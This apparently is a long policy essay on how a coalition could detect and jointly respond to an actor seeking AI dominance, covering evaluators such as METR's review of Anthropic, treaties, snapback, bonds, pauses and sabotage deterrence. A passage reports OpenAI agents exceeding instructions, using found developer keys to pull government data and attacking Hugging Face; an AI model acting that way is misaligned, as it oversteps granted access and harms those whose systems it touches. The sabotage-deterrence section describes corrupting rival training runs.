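Economists use the term "global game" for a situation like the holders', in which people must coordinate but each sees the facts with a small private error. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced global games in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993) and showed that even tiny errors can leave only one possible outcome in a game that would otherwise have two. In *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (1998), Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied the idea to speculators attacking a currency, where an attack succeeds only if enough of them join.

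For example, suppose each of the five holders plans to act if its own reading is above 30, and one gets a reading of exactly 30. It can estimate the true share fairly well, but it doesn't know whether its error was higher or lower than the others'. Its reading is therefore equally likely to rank anywhere from highest to lowest among the five. This means the number of others with higher readings is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, so the chance that at least two of them will act is 3 in 5.

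With a gain of 4 and a loss of 6, a holder needs a chance of exactly 0.6, so this one could either act or stay out. If the loss were 7, it would need about 0.64 and would stay out. A holder that reads 30.1 could work out that partners with readings near 30 would not act. The line would in effect move to 30.1, where the same calculation would move it again. It would stop only when the sixth holder had become so dangerous that stopping it was worth about 4.7 to each responder instead of 4. If the loss were 5, the line would move down, and the holders would start to respond before the sixth had reached 30.

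The announced number therefore has little effect when each holder relies on its own reading, because holders decide when to act based on what they stand to gain or lose. More accurate instruments don't change this. If the error fell from 2 points to 0.2, a holder that read exactly 30 would still have no idea where its reading ranked among the five.

The full theory also assumes that a player would act alone if the situation were extreme enough. That may not be true of the holders, since one holder cannot stop the sixth at any share. If it isn't true, it is also always possible that the holders never respond, which makes private measurement look even worse.

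People follow this logic only partly. Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels tested it in *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004), with groups of 15 people who chose between a safe payment and a risky one. The risky option paid an amount that varied between 10 and 90, but only if enough of the group chose it, and a higher amount required fewer people. The experimenters told everyone the true amount in some sessions, and in others showed each participant a private number within 10 of it.

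Most participants in both kinds of session used a simple cutoff, taking the risk when the number was high enough. Those with public information used lower cutoffs, so their groups coordinated successfully more often. Public information did not appear to make behaviour harder to predict, although in theory it might, because it allows more than one outcome. Groups with private information still coordinated, but less readily, which suggests that measuring separately would delay the holders' response but might not prevent it.

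### What one verdict changes

Suppose instead that one body measures the share and publishes only "crossed" or "not crossed". If the holders trust it, an announcement of "crossed" ends the chain from 31 to 27 to 23, because no holder has to consider that the true share might be below 30, or that a partner thinks it might be.

Nicolas Inostroza and Alessandro Pavan studied announcements of this kind in *Adversarial Coordination and Public Information Design*. Their main example is a regulator that tests a bank and wants investors not to withdraw their money. Each investor has some private information about the bank, and the regulator plans for the worst case, in which investors withdraw whenever that would be a reasonable response to what they know. The best announcement makes all the investors do the same thing, although they may still disagree about how healthy the bank is. Each can predict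 what the others will do without knowing what they think. Under some conditions, the regulator only needs to announce whether the bank passed or failed.

For the holders, joining the response corresponds to leaving money in the bank. A bare verdict may then work better than a detailed report. If the inspectors published a share of 30.2 percent, everyone would know that the case was marginal, and a nervous holder might wonder whether others were nervous too. If they announced only that the line had been crossed, the holders couldn't tell 30.2 percent from 36. But Inostroza and Pavan's regulator commits to its rule beforehand, and investors believe that it follows the rule. If the holders suspected that the inspectors had announced a crossing under pressure, the verdict would reassure them much less.

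The holders should also agree that the verdict triggers the response, whatever their own readings. After a verdict of "crossed", a holder that reads 27 would conclude that the inspectors were wrong, since its own error is never more than 2 points. It might still join the response because it expects the others to, so even a wrong verdict can set the response off. Another paper by Morris and Shin, *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), shows that people who want to match one another put more weight on public information than its accuracy justifies, so an error in it misleads them all. A false "crossed" could start an embargo against a holder that had done nothing, and a false "not crossed" could keep the coalition from acting until it was too late.

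### Five candidates for the job

A declaring body is whoever is entitled to announce that the line has been crossed.

| Declaring body | What it can see | Who can silence it | How fast it can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The watched holder | Almost everything, including its own plans | Its own leaders | Immediately, if they want it to |
| A rival | Public data and its own intelligence | The watched holder, with a side deal | Within days, but others may not believe it |
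| A state | Whatever its laws or a company's consent allow | Its own politicians, or a company that refuses access | Days to months |
| An international inspectorate | Whatever the treaty opens to it | Member states, especially powerful ones | Often months or years |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal data and staff | The company, by redacting reports or ending access | Weeks, or continuously if they stay |

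The actor being watched knows the most about whether it has crossed a line, and sometimes nobody else knows anything. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested a set of reporting rules on ten AI incidents and concluded that a threshold is useless if it depends on data that no one holds. They added that a developer may see its model helping with a weapon, or a thief copying the model, without ever seeing the harm that follows. Yet the EU's and California's incident rules mostly apply only after harm has occurred. In California, the theft of a model counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or damage to property. An executive who stole a model to prepare to seize power would cause none of these until the seizure began.

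A rival has the opposite weakness. It has a strong incentive to look for a crossing and little to stop it from announcing one, but it would also gain from an embargo on an innocent competitor, so the others would discount its accusation, perhaps rightly. A right to demand an inspection might suit it better than a right to announce the result. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members such a right, but none used it in the first 25 years, so the holders might want inspections that don't require an accusation.

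A state, unlike a rival, can compel a company to answer, but much current testing relies on the company's consent. In a written answer of 3 December, published as UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a British minister said that the country's AI Security Institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". Three months earlier, Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. A company close to a red line could also refuse testing. The state may also be the actor that others need to watch. Gomez and colleagues' rules discarded a case of military AI targeting because they leave out whatever existing regulation already exempts. That exclusion would be a serious gap in a tripwire meant to catch a ruler who was automating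 an army.

No international inspectorate for AI exists yet, but older bodies give some idea of how one might work. Gomez and colleagues recommend copying the World Health Organization's list of diseases, such as smallpox and new kinds of influenza, that states must report however few people are ill. They think an AI event deserves the same treatment when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. An attempt to seize power through AI could easily meet all three conditions. Such a rule leaves little room for argument when the trigger is a dated test result, but more when it is an event such as a coup, because people dispute what counts as one.

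The record on speed is less encouraging. An Iranian exile group revealed a secret enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002, and the International Atomic Energy Agency began inspecting it the next year. The agency's board of member states formally found Iran in breach of its obligations only in September 2005. The inspectors had reported many of the facts much earlier, but the decision was up to governments that were still negotiating. If the holders create an inspectorate, they should probably let the inspectors issue the verdict.

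### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Embedded evaluators have had the best recent trial. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people conducted about fifteen staff interviews and reviewed data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that METR is funded by donations and that most of what the public knows about the risks of AI comes from AI companies.

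The trigger variable was unusually hard to measure. Anthropic's policy draws a line at a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two would have before. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that doubling each researcher's productivity would not be enough. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and gains from more staff or chips don't count. The trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The doubling can be either observed or expected.

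METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the capability index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The team guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

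The line at 2 falls well inside all these ranges, much as the holders' line at 30 falls within the error of a reading of 31. Careful people with the same evidence could easily disagree, and to some extent they did. METR's staff were not unanimous about the doubling. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had not worked on the investigation. She read the report and Anthropic's policy together and thought that the company had already crossed its line.

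METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. The public version described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It thought that the public wording understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

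METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking that the models had not.

An actor that reports on itself can weaken a signal without lying. "Less than 2" was a defensible summary of 1.97, but it put Anthropic on the safe side of its own line, and only an outsider with the private report could see how close it was. METR had complained before. In a review that May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey that was weak evidence about the overall risk.

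METR could not show its readers most of the evidence either. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to say when Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says in its opening summary that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence behind them. Anthropic said the information "could accelerate other AI developers." The redacted material included forecasts for future models.

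These redactions matter less for coordination than they first appear to, because a coalition needs a verdict it can trust more than it needs the data. Publishing everything could also help a rival seeking dominance catch up. But the company being watched chose what to remove, which makes the verdict harder to trust. Anthropic allowed METR's main conclusions to be published, though a company trying to hide that it had crossed a red line might block them.

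Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner traced the change through three versions of Anthropic's stock-market prospectus. In the first, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. In the version of 10 November, it said it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not because of anything it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

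Declaring a crossing based on expectation can save months. Test scores measure finished models, which come from research done months earlier, so a body that waits for the scores will always be late. If Anthropic did cross the line by 15 July, its announcement came almost four months later. A holder gaining two points of computing power a month would have gained nearly eight in that time. But an expectation is much harder for outsiders to check. The prospectus did not say which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

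The announcement was also easy to miss. Zinner found no separate notice in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors' lawyers read amended prospectuses closely, and journalists soon reported on this one, but a holder judging whether its partners have seen the announcement would prefer a more prominent one. METR, which was independent, had published an estimate with a wide range, while the company itself stated plainly in the prospectus that the line had been crossed.

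Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of Britain's House of Commons, then asked Anthropic on 27 November for the full report. The company refused on 4 December. Writing on its behalf, White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, said it broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not share the missing material, and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied for the committee the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

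Byrne's proposal is close to what a coalition would want. A second body could read the full report in private and tell everyone only whether the evidence supports METR's conclusion. Rivals would learn nothing that could speed up their own research, and nobody would have to rely on a single evaluator's word. This arrangement would work better if the holders agreed on the second body before the first report came out.

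### What the White House Accord keeps inside the company

On 29 September 2026, while METR was still at work, President Donald Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

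- internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

Trump published the two-page text and the signatures on social media, so the companies' promises are public. The auditors' reports go to the board committee, and Mascellino's account mentions no duty to publish the findings. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

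This may be a reasonable design for preventing accidents, since the people who hear about a fault are the ones who can fix it. But it sends the information to the wrong people for resisting dominance. If an auditor at one company found that its chief executive was using the strongest model to gain control over rivals, the other five signatories might never hear of it. The independent committee could confront the chief executive if its members were brave and had the power to act.

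The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and these meetings could become a channel for warnings. The group is promising for this purpose because it includes leading developers and Nvidia, whose chips an embargo would have to withhold. However, all six companies are American, so holders in other countries would get no warning through the accord.

### Access without the right to speak

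Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further by pledging to give outside evaluators employee-like access. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic will take this step on its own but wants the rest of the industry to join in the other measures for slowing progress.

Such evaluators could learn much that METR did not. METR worked from records and interviews, and Anthropic could decline any of its requests. METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models. Brinsa notes that one of the most useful facts it got was when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff, because a model can speed up research for months before the public hears of it. Evaluators who stayed in the building would know as soon as most staff had a new model, and could report every month instead of once after eleven weeks.

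Employee-like access has limits too. Most employees would not know about a plan among a dozen executives, and an evaluator with an ordinary engineer's access might not either, unless it could see records of everyone's use of the strongest models, including the chief executive's. A company can also give an evaluator full access and still control what the evaluator publishes. The pledge would help a coalition far more if it also let evaluators publish a one-word verdict on a fixed date without the company's approval, even if the company could still redact the evidence.

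A company could still block the verdict by locking the evaluators out, so the holders need a rule for missing verdicts. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance in any quarter that a company has crossed the line. If it has, it blocks the verdict half the time. If it hasn't, the verdict is late for some innocent reason 5 percent of the time. When a verdict is missing, the chance that the company has crossed the line is then 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.045), or about 53 percent. That is too uncertain to justify an immediate embargo but far too high to ignore. The holders could give the company two weeks to let the evaluators finish, and treat a verdict still missing after that as a crossing. An innocent company could easily comply, and one that had crossed the line would gain only two weeks by blocking the verdict.

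## Tying a response to the line

Suppose the evaluators publish on time, and all five holders read that the sixth has passed 25 percent of the world's AI computing power. The embargo will cost them money from the first day, but most of the benefit will come later. A chip maker among them will lose far more than a holder that sells nothing to the sixth, which can push for a firm response without losing any sales. Each holder also has an incentive to free-ride if the others can succeed without it.

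Waiting is also easy to justify. Suppose the five would all act together in whichever month they chose, success is worth 6 to each, and each loses 2 by responding, whether or not the response works. A response this month has a 90 percent chance of working, so it is worth 3.4 to each on average, and the chance falls by five percentage points with each month of delay. But the sixth holder might also stop by itself, perhaps because it accepts a deal or runs short of electricity. If the five put the chance of that above about 10 percent a month, they do better to wait a month. Once a response has only a 50 percent chance of working, a 6 percent chance that the sixth holder will stop by itself is enough to justify waiting. Because this threshold falls as their position worsens, a slightly optimistic coalition may keep waiting until a response is no longer worth trying.

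### A red line with no plan behind it

On 20 August 2012, during Syria's civil war, a reporter asked President Barack Obama about the country's chemical weapons. Obama said a red line for the United States would be "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", and that this would change his calculus. He did not say how much use would cross the line or how he would respond.

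The first crossings were small. In June 2013 the White House concluded that Syrian forces had used the nerve agent sarin several times, killing 100 to 150 people, and promised the rebels more help. On 21 August, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, outside Damascus, killing 1,429 people according to an American assessment. Obama prepared missile strikes, but on 29 August Britain's House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against taking part. Two days later Obama announced that he wanted to strike but would ask Congress first, and Congress looked likely to refuse.

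On 9 September Secretary of State John Kerry remarked that Syria could avoid an attack by giving up all its chemical weapons. Russia took up the idea, and five days later the United States and Russia had a plan. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and by June 2014 about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals had left the country.

Jeffrey Goldberg's article *The Obama Doctrine* (2016) records both of the usual verdicts on Obama's decision not to enforce his red line in Syria. Leon Panetta, Obama's former defence secretary, thought that a president who draws a red line risks the country's credibility by not enforcing it. Obama was proud of his decision, and could point out that missiles would not have destroyed the chemical stockpile. Later events partly support both views. Syria had kept or rebuilt some of its sarin, and used it at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. But the threat of force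 had led to the removal of far more of the arsenal than a few days of bombing could have destroyed.

The episode is more worrying for the five holders than either verdict suggests. After Syria crossed the line, Obama and his allies still had to decide whether to respond, how, and with whose permission, and their most important partner dropped out within nine days. Luckily for them, Syria was not getting stronger in the meantime. Removing the declared chemicals took ten months from the Ghouta attack, and in ten months the sixth holder would grow from 25 percent to 45 percent.

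### Reversing the default

Under a snapback rule, a penalty returns unless members vote to stop it, whereas most coalitions do nothing until enough members vote to act.

The best-known example comes from the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. The Western governments wanted to be able to restore the UN's sanctions if Iran broke the deal, but Russia or China could have vetoed any new resolution. Security Council Resolution 2231 got round this in three steps:

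1. A party to the deal notifies the Council of what it considers significant non-performance.
2. The Council has 30 days to pass a resolution that keeps the sanctions relief going.
3. If it does not pass one, the old sanctions return.

A veto could now block only the continuation of the sanctions relief, so Britain or France could bring the sanctions back even if the other fourteen members of the Council objected.

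The United States was the first to try to trigger the automatic return of UN sanctions on Iran. It had left the nuclear deal in 2018, but in August 2020 it notified the Security Council that Iran was in breach, arguing that the resolution still listed the United States as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen members rejected this, and the Council's president took no action. Washington declared the sanctions restored, and almost everyone ignored the declaration. The process was automatic once an entitled country started it, but the rule did not settle which countries were entitled.

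Britain, France and Germany had a stronger claim. They gave notice on 28 August 2025 and offered to delay the sanctions by up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September, only four of the fifteen members voted to continue the relief. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a delay also got four votes, and the sanctions returned on 28 September.

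Iran, Russia and China rejected the result. They argued that the Europeans had skipped the deal's dispute procedure and failed to meet their obligations under it. The Europeans replied that they had begun that procedure in January 2020. On 18 October, when Resolution 2231 was due to expire, Iran, Russia and China announced that the resolution and all its restrictions had ended, so some countries treated the sanctions as back in force while others did not.

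Snapback prevented a veto from blocking the return of sanctions, but it didn't prevent delay. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, and the Europeans waited six years to respond with snapback, largely because they hoped for a settlement. They used it seven weeks before their right to do so expired, and the deadline may have prompted the decision as much as the breach did.

The five holders could copy the reversed default without requiring a complaint. The inspectors' verdict would start the embargo, which would continue unless four of the five voted to stop it. To win that vote, the sixth holder would have to buy four members, whereas it could block a response by buying two if the embargo needed four votes to begin. Buying three would still wreck the embargo in practice, because a chip maker can vote for an embargo and go on selling. The agreement should also settle beforehand what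 counts as a valid verdict, since any doubt gives a reluctant member a respectable reason to do nothing.

### Releasing the others from their own limits

A response is easier to carry out if the responders would want to do it anyway. The naval treaties of the 1930s used this idea. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the United States, Britain and Japan, but France and Italy did not accept those limits. An escalator clause therefore allowed a member that felt threatened by an outsider's new ships to build more than its limit. That member had to tell the others how much more it would build and why, and they could then build more in proportion.

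Japan left the next round of talks in January 1936. That March, the United States, Britain and France signed a second London treaty without Japan, limiting new battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns. One of the treaty's two kinds of escalator clause would automatically raise the gun limit to 16 inches if Japan had not accepted the 14-inch limit by 1 April 1937. Japan refused, and the United States redesigned its two newest battleships for 16-inch guns. Britain had to order guns for its new ships before the deadline, so those ships kept 14-inch guns.

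The limit on tonnage had no such date. A member that wanted to exceed it because of an outsider's ships had to give notice and consult the others. In February 1938 the three governments asked Japan to confirm that it was not building anything above 35,000 tons. Japan declined to say. The governments treated the refusal as sufficient grounds, gave notice at the end of March, and raised the limit to 45,000 tons on 30 June. Japan had begun the *Yamato*, which displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns, the previous November.

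The escalator clauses worked in the sense that members used them. No member had an incentive to leave the response to others, since each wanted larger ships for its own protection. But the clauses did not stop Japan from building, and members based the new limit on what they suspected, while Japan had hidden a ship far larger than that limit allowed.

Anthropic's reservation that it may lower its safeguards if a competitor passes a threshold without them resembles an escalator clause, as does the withdrawal clause that Finke recommends for a treaty limiting AI. Finke has in mind a country outside the treaty that obtains enough chips to match the leading members. Members could then leave on four months' notice, which is short compared with 86 other international agreements but long enough for the sixth holder to gain eight points. Using such a clause would also remove whatever safety the five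 had gained from their limits, so it makes sense to try an embargo first and use the escalator only if the embargo fails.

### Soldiers who make a response hard to avoid

A tripwire force is a small military unit stationed where an attacker cannot avoid hitting it, such as the Western troops in West Berlin during the Cold War. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling asked what those few thousand troops could do against the Soviet army, and answered: "Bluntly, they can die." Their deaths were supposed to make it politically impossible for the United States to stay out.

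Dan Reiter and Paul Poast doubt that small tripwire forces deter attacks. In *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), they argue that the deaths of a few soldiers may not create much pressure for war, since a government can also respond by withdrawing. A small force also does little to slow an attacker. If the attacker can take what it wants within days, the defender must decide whether to start a much larger war to get it back. They therefore expect deterrence to come from forces large enough to affect the fighting.

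Korea illustrates both halves of the argument. The last American combat regiment left the South in June 1949, and about 500 military advisers stayed behind. They did not deter North Korea, which invaded a year later and took Seoul in three days. President Harry Truman sent an army mainly because he feared further communist attacks elsewhere and wanted to protect the standing of the United Nations, and he would probably have done so even without the advisers there. After the war the United States kept tens of thousands of troops in the South, and the North has not invaded again.

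The five holders could create something similar by running some of their own services in each other's data centres, so that an attack on one would hurt them all. The services would have to be important enough that losing them would hurt, because a holder could move minor ones elsewhere and stay out of the quarrel. But a holder might reasonably hesitate to leave such important services in a rival's building.

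### Bonds and keys

Posting money may be a simpler way to make a promised response credible than stationing soldiers. Mengesha suggests that participants in a registry of response plans post bonds and forfeit them if they fail to act when their declared triggers are met. In the earlier example, where all five holders benefit from a successful embargo, acting was at most 2 worse than staying out for a holder that gave each of the others at least a 0.4 chance of acting. A bond worth slightly more than 2 would make acting the better choice for any such holder. The five could pay the forfeited bonds to the members that acted, which would also compensate those with the most to lose.

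Companies may not want to sign. Mengesha notes that vague plans preserve a company's bargaining power over regulators and competitors, and that precise ones take discretion away from its managers. A bond is useful because it removes that discretion. It also works only if it is large compared with the business at stake. A chip maker that earns $50 billion a year from the sixth holder would forfeit a $1 billion bond to keep the contract.

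Some of the proposals that Finke surveys would build the response into the hardware. Members of a treaty would hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and could halt a violator by withholding them. Suppose the sixth holder's chips needed fresh permission every month from at least three of the other five. If three of the five simply did nothing, the chips would stop, and nobody would have to send soldiers or search for smuggled parts.

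Such keys don't exist on anything like this scale, and the strongest holder has the least reason to accept them. They would also let three holders shut down a fourth that had done nothing wrong. The holders could make a refusal valid only after a published verdict, but someone would have to build that condition into the chips as well.

### Pausing together

Companies could also agree to stop their own work. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett describe a scheme in which developers would test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its research and tell the others, who would pause related work. The developers would study the danger and add safeguards, and each would resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

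Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to run the scheme. Companies could join voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with one another, or all hire the same auditor and agree to pause when any of their models failed. A law could also require them to take part. Voluntary participation is the easiest to start but also the easiest to abandon. A legal requirement would be the most reliable option, provided a government was willing to impose it.

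The two in the middle could break competition law, which Alaga and Schuett recognised as a serious obstacle. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and a promise by several companies to delay their products looks much like a promise to restrict supply. A safety motive may not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's defence that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings. An embargo by five holders could be even harder to defend than a pause, because courts have often treated an agreement among competitors to cut off a rival as an illegal boycott.

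AI companies disagree about how much they need the government's help to coordinate. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support." Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Both can be right, because a company can test its own models, let in evaluators and publish the results without asking anyone, but it takes a larger legal risk if it makes its pace depend on a competitor's. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

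In 2020 the United States used the Defense Production Act to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment under official supervision, with a defence against antitrust suits. A similar permit could cover a response that starts only after an outside body rules that the line has been crossed, and that ends on a fixed date. The permit would have to exist before the line is crossed, because companies are unlikely to begin an embargo while they are unsure whether it is legal.

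States would face no antitrust suits, but they trust each other less. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that governments agree on when to slow AI development instead of trying to negotiate a permanent limit on its speed. Warning signs might include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, or an unusual jump in chip use. When these signs showed danger approaching faster than safeguards, specified steps in development would slow or pause. Wagman, who once chaired the risk group of the international body against money laundering, does not expect perfect verification, but aims to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that both sides prefer to comply.

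All of these pauses were designed for dangerous models, a risk that every developer would like to avoid. They work badly against an actor seeking dominance. If the sixth holder's model failed a test that required all six to pause, and the sixth kept working, it would move ahead while the other five kept their word and stopped. The agreement needs a second rule for that case, under which the five keep working and direct the response at whoever failed to stop.

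### OpenAI stops first

OpenAI paused the training of its latest models on 25 September 2026. A few hours earlier, it had said it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents went beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. In one, agents found developer keys and used them to collect data from the Department of Education, though all of it turned out to be public. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online.

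Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the pause was OpenAI's second in three months. The first came after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again in future.

OpenAI had no agreement that its rivals would stop too, and its condition for resuming concerned only its own safeguards. It could not count on the government to hold the others back either. When asked about AI that week, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China.

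*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's later announcement, on 30 November, that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said that no incident had prompted it.

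These decisions are good evidence that a leading company will sometimes make a real sacrifice without a guarantee from its rivals. That weakens the most pessimistic view of the holders' problem, in which nobody ever goes first. The decisions are weaker evidence that a pause by one company will lead the others to pause. OpenAI reacted to incidents, Anthropic raised its own standard, and neither had published a line beforehand at which the other should stop. A competitor that wanted to match OpenAI's pause would have had to decide within days which work to halt and for how long.

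Anthropic has since adopted a rule that is much easier to copy. It has set the waiting period that Amodei proposed for new models at 14 days, and Amodei has said that the wait could become longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The trigger and the response are both clear. The rule binds only Anthropic, but another company could adopt the same waiting period at any time. Amodei would prefer a law, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists speed limits on self-improving AI among five principles for legislation. It rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because a stop might let authoritarian states get ahead.

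### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

A state might not need partners if it could wreck a rival's AI project by itself. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base a theory of deterrence on this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that no great power would let another build AI that could dominate it. A threatened state would first spy on the project, then sabotage it quietly, for example by corrupting a training run. If that failed, it might launch cyberattacks on the data centres' power supply or cooling, and in the end it could bomb the data centres. Since every state can expect this response, each should be deterred from trying. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy.

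The threat avoids much of the trouble the five holders face. One state can carry it out without waiting for a coalition, and a state that fears domination has a strong motive to act. To make the threat safer, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would also have states set out in advance which steps they would take and in what order, build data centres away from cities, and allow more inspection so that rivals do not attack by mistake.

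Critics have focused on how a state would know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that chips and data centres are visible but algorithmic breakthroughs are not, so a state could miss a real bid for dominance or attack a project that posed no such threat. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic supports this, because its range was wide even though METR had the company's consent, and a foreign spy would usually know less.

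Even a good intelligence service could raise many false alarms. Suppose 5 percent of large projects are bids for dominance, and the service raises an alarm for 80 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest. Only about 30 percent of its alarms would be genuine, so a state that attacked at every alarm would hit an innocent project more than twice as often as a guilty one. A state that waited for stronger evidence might act too late to stop a real bid.

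Defenders of the idea can reply that the ladder begins with mild steps. A state that is 30 percent sure a line has been crossed can slow a training run without killing anyone, and save its missiles for a case that leaves little doubt. This is sensible if the target cannot tell sabotage from an ordinary fault, or chooses not to retaliate. But secret sabotage is not a public signal, so it does not bring in other holders. It also gives the target a reason to hide its project better, which makes the next alarm less reliable.

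### When Anthropic kept to its limits

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense wanted to be free to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic had declared that it would not allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, upheld both limits in a public statement on 26 February and accepted that the company might lose its contracts. The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep it out of military contractors' work too.

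OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department that same night. *Our agreement with the Department of War*, which set out the terms, lists three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no use of OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract language OpenAI published allowed "all lawful purposes" and tied the limits largely to existing law and policy. OpenAI said it opposed the designation of Anthropic and had asked the government to offer every AI company the same terms. A few days later, after heavy criticism, it added more explicit wording on surveillance.

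Other support for Anthropic came mostly from individuals. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their companies to hold the same two limits. They argued that the department could play the companies off against each other only while none knew where the others stood, which is almost exactly how the theory describes the problem of common knowledge. When Anthropic sued, several dozen employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed a supporting brief in their own names, and Microsoft filed one as a company. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September, although a court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional.

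On one reading, OpenAI undercut the only company that was holding out. OpenAI says it negotiated much the same protections and tried to calm the dispute. The documents are consistent with both accounts, because the two companies' limits sound alike but differ in who decides whether a use is allowed. Under a general permission for lawful uses, that decision depends heavily on how the government reads the law.

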